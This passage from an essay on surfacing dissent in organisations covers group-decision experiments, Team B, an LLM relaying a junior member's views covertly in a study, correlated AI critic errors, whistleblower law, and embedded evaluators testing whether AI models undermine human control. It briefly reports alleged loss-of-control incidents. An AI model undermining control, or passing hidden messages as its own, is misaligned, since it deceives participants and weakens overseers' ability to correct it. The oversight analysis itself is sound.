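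This evidence suggests that the engineer who doubts the lab's nine-month forecast would help more by saying so than by agreeing to play devil's advocate. But Nemeth measured thoughts and ideas, not whether groups made good decisions, and her script prevented the devil's advocate from adapting to what the others said.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, studied real discussions among 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all three members favoured the same option beforehand, and in others they were split. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer. A devil's advocate reduced this bias, but a real split among members reduced it more. Differences in confidence partly explained the result.

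### Private estimates and leaders who speak last

A group can use only the disagreements it knows about. If members write down their estimates and reasons before they meet, a lone doubter doesn't have to decide whether to break an apparent consensus.

In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked 135 groups to choose among four job candidates. Members could identify the best candidate only by pooling their facts, a setup known as a hidden profile. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite hardly ever succeeded. Groups that began with a disagreement did better, even when nobody had favoured the right candidate. The experiment supports private estimates only indirectly, because the researchers created the disagreements instead of uncovering hidden ones. If ten reviewers all sincerely estimated nine months, writing their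 estimates down would not help, because there would be no disagreement to reveal.

A leader who speaks first can make a disagreement look smaller than it is. Suppose the director expects nine months and the other nine reviewers privately expect twelve. If all ten write down their figures first, the average is 11.7 months. If the director announces his first and the others move a third of the way toward it, the average falls to 10.8. People working alone moved about that far toward an outside estimate in Minson and Mueller's experiment. The gap between the director and the other reviewers also shrinks from three months to two, so he sees more support for his view than he had.

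The experiments on directive leaders also support having leaders wait to give their views. But the leaders in those experiments generally pressed for their own solution as well as announcing it, so the results don't show how much timing matters by itself. Speaking last also achieves little if everyone already knows what the leader thinks, and staff at Anthropic and OpenAI can read their chief executives' forecasts in the news.

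### A rival panel with its own bias

In 1976, George H. W. Bush, as director of the CIA, let panels of outsiders examine the secret evidence that government analysts used to judge Soviet nuclear forces. Critics had accused the analysts of complacency. The best-known panel, usually called Team B, assessed Soviet strategic aims under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes. Its organizers deliberately chose people whose view of the Soviet threat was darker than the official one.

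Team B concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority and believed it could fight and win a nuclear war. It found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines by means other than sound, but suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one in secret. Analysts of Iraq's weapons later made the same mistake when they treated a search that found nothing as a sign that something was hidden. Team B also expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, about twice as many as it actually had.

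Pipes reasonably complained that American analysts assumed Soviet planners thought as they did. But a 1989 CIA review found that the official estimates had repeatedly overstated how quickly the Soviet Union would modernize its nuclear forces. Team B was therefore pushing the analysts further toward an error they were already making.

Its members' dissent was sincere, but it all came from one side. An AI lab would have the same problem if it filled a review panel only with people who thought its forecasts were too cautious, or only with people who thought they were hype. A better panel would include both, and the lab would later score the panelists' forecasts along with its own.

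### Can an AI model speak up for the junior member?

Lower-ranking people may keep their doubts to themselves because objecting is risky. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could help. They divided 96 people in South Korea into 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". Each group discussed whom to promote or which contractor to hire. Instructions steered the seniors toward the safe option and the junior toward a riskier one. The seniors would also decide whether the junior received a bonus.

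Every group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In half of the groups, a model joined the chat after every eight messages and questioned the majority view. In the other half, the junior could also send the model private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own. The seniors did not know about this channel.

| Juniors' average rating, from 1 to 7 | No AI | AI raised its own objections | AI also relayed the junior's views |
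|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalized | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Juniors were happier when the model raised its own objections, but felt less safe when it relayed the juniors' own objections. Several had expected the group to take their opinions more seriously if they came from the AI, but then watched the seniors dismiss those opinions. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

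Group decisions matched the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time, and the AI changed the decisions little. The tasks had no correct answer, so Lee and colleagues could not test whether the AI improved decisions, and only 12 juniors tried each version. Still, the result suggests that in a real organization, an AI critic can make a discussion feel more open without changing the decision, and managers may then wrongly believe they have dealt with dissent.

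Another weakness of asking several AI models for criticism is that similar models may make the same errors. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* that uniform groups of people or AI agents settle too early on whatever first looks promising. They recommend teams of agents that reason in different ways. Their argument relies on theoretical models and the history of science, but Elliot Kim and colleagues reported some direct evidence of shared errors in 2025. On one set of tests, when two language models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

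Suppose each AI adviser notices 60% of the flaws in a plan. If three advisers make unrelated mistakes, all three will miss a given flaw only 0.4³, or 6.4%, of the time. But suppose that no current model can notice 30% of flaws, and that each adviser independently notices six in seven of the rest. Each still finds 60% overall, but the chance that all three miss a flaw is now:

0.3 + 0.7 × (1/7)³ ≈ 30%

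An AI lab that uses its own model to critique its plans is especially prone to this problem, because the same staff wrote the plans and trained the model.

### Reporting a concern from inside

Employees can see a problem earlier than any outsider. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large frontier developers to give staff who handle catastrophic risks an anonymous way to report them. The company must update the person who made the report each month on any investigation, and show the reports to its officers and directors at least once a quarter. This should reduce the filtering that happens when a warning passes through several managers. But the reports still go to the company's own leaders, who are free to continue despite the warning.

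The same law forbids companies to punish these employees for reporting a serious danger to the state attorney general or federal authorities. This protection is mostly limited to risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and to breaches of the law itself. An engineer who thinks the schedule is unrealistic, or that the lab exaggerates its lead, would not be protected for saying so. An employee who is worried but has little data, like Roger Boisjoly before the Challenger launch, might not be sure that his concern qualified. The attorney general can seek fines, but a report does not itself stop a training run. In the European Union, general whistleblower protections cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026.

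The courts are slower but can demand internal records. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. The case could uncover messages and security reviews showing whether anyone at OpenAI had raised doubts before the summer's incidents.

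In 2024, OpenAI gave its board's safety and security committee the power to delay a launch until the company had addressed safety concerns. Directors are more detached from a project than the people building it, but they depend on managers for information, as NASA's senior officials did before the Challenger launch.

### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Outside reviewers have caught overconfidence at a lab, as METR did in its review of Anthropic's February risk report. But such reviews often come late. In mid-October 2026, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio was still reviewing a chapter of a report Anthropic issued in August. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

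Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company while it trains and uses its models. Dario Amodei promised in September 2026 to admit them, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The main terms of three of these arrangements are in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

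| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff on site for six weeks |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models try to undermine human control | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessors, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Agreed models, periods and questions | OpenAI's alignment tests |

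The evaluators are only partly independent, because the companies choose them. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. But *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic is paying for an evaluation by Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already runs a joint business group. METR has more freedom to offend a lab because of its funding. It reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

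Professional background, as well as money, could weaken an evaluator's independence. Many evaluators come from the same small field as the labs' safety staff and may share their assumptions about how capable AI will become. They could still find a broken safeguard, but they may be less likely to question a forecast of rapid progress.

Evaluators looking for suppressed doubts also need to talk freely to staff. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo may speak only to employees OpenAI selects, though it can suggest names. Suppose 10 of 100 employees doubt a safeguard and Apollo interviews five. Apollo would have about a 42% chance of meeting at least one doubter if it chose the five at random, but might have no chance if managers put forward only people they considered reliable.

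Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can disclose OpenAI's refusal to confirm something. Employees may also be reluctant to speak. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of the researchers OpenAI fired in October blamed their dismissal on how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

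The evaluators should see evidence earlier than traditional auditors do. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own monitors may have missed. But OpenAI's pilots are short. A four-month visit will cover about one launch at the pace OpenAI kept during Robinson's time there. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that this limited access falls short of Altman's pledge.

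Neither company has said that an outside evaluator may stop a training run or a release. The evaluators' influence comes from publishing. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly challenge the narrow redactions that Anthropic may require. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. A critical report could embarrass a company into changing course, although it may appear only after the company has decided whether to proceed.

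A government could supply the missing power to stop a dangerous project. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026. Under the bill, only the commerce secretary could seek an order to halt training, and only from a single federal court in Washington. The secretary would have to prove an imminent risk and show that nothing less restrictive would work. Each order would expire after 45 days. The bill would also prevent states from requiring independent evaluations, though Anthropic has since promised to rewrite the part that limits the states. Wiblin accepts that the company has reason to fear giving broad powers to a hostile administration, but objects that a single official could leave a dangerous project running.

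### Who checks a government program?

In 2004, after the Iraq error, Congress required the director of national intelligence to make sure that American intelligence agencies conduct "alternative analysis", in which analysts challenge the prevailing view. These analysts can see secret evidence before a decision, but they work for the agencies whose conclusions they question. The current director, Jay Clayton, also has the task of keeping America ahead in AI.

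Inspectors general, who investigate government departments from within, have more independence and can examine classified records. Intelligence employees can take an urgent concern to Congress through them without leaking it. But an inspector general can only recommend changes, and the president can dismiss one. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 in one night, including the one at the Pentagon. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office must report on major systems before they enter full production, which is early enough to matter, but in May 2025 the defense secretary ordered it to cut its staff by about half. Congress can stop a program by refusing to fund it, but only if its members know there is a problem.

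China's government can halt a company's project far more easily than America's can, and its auditors and Communist Party inspectors can demand nearly any record. But they are not independent of the leaders who set the targets, and they often step in late. In 2022, party investigators opened a case against the head of the national chip fund, which the government had created eight years earlier. They were looking for corruption, which officials can report much more safely than doubts that the leadership's goal is realistic.
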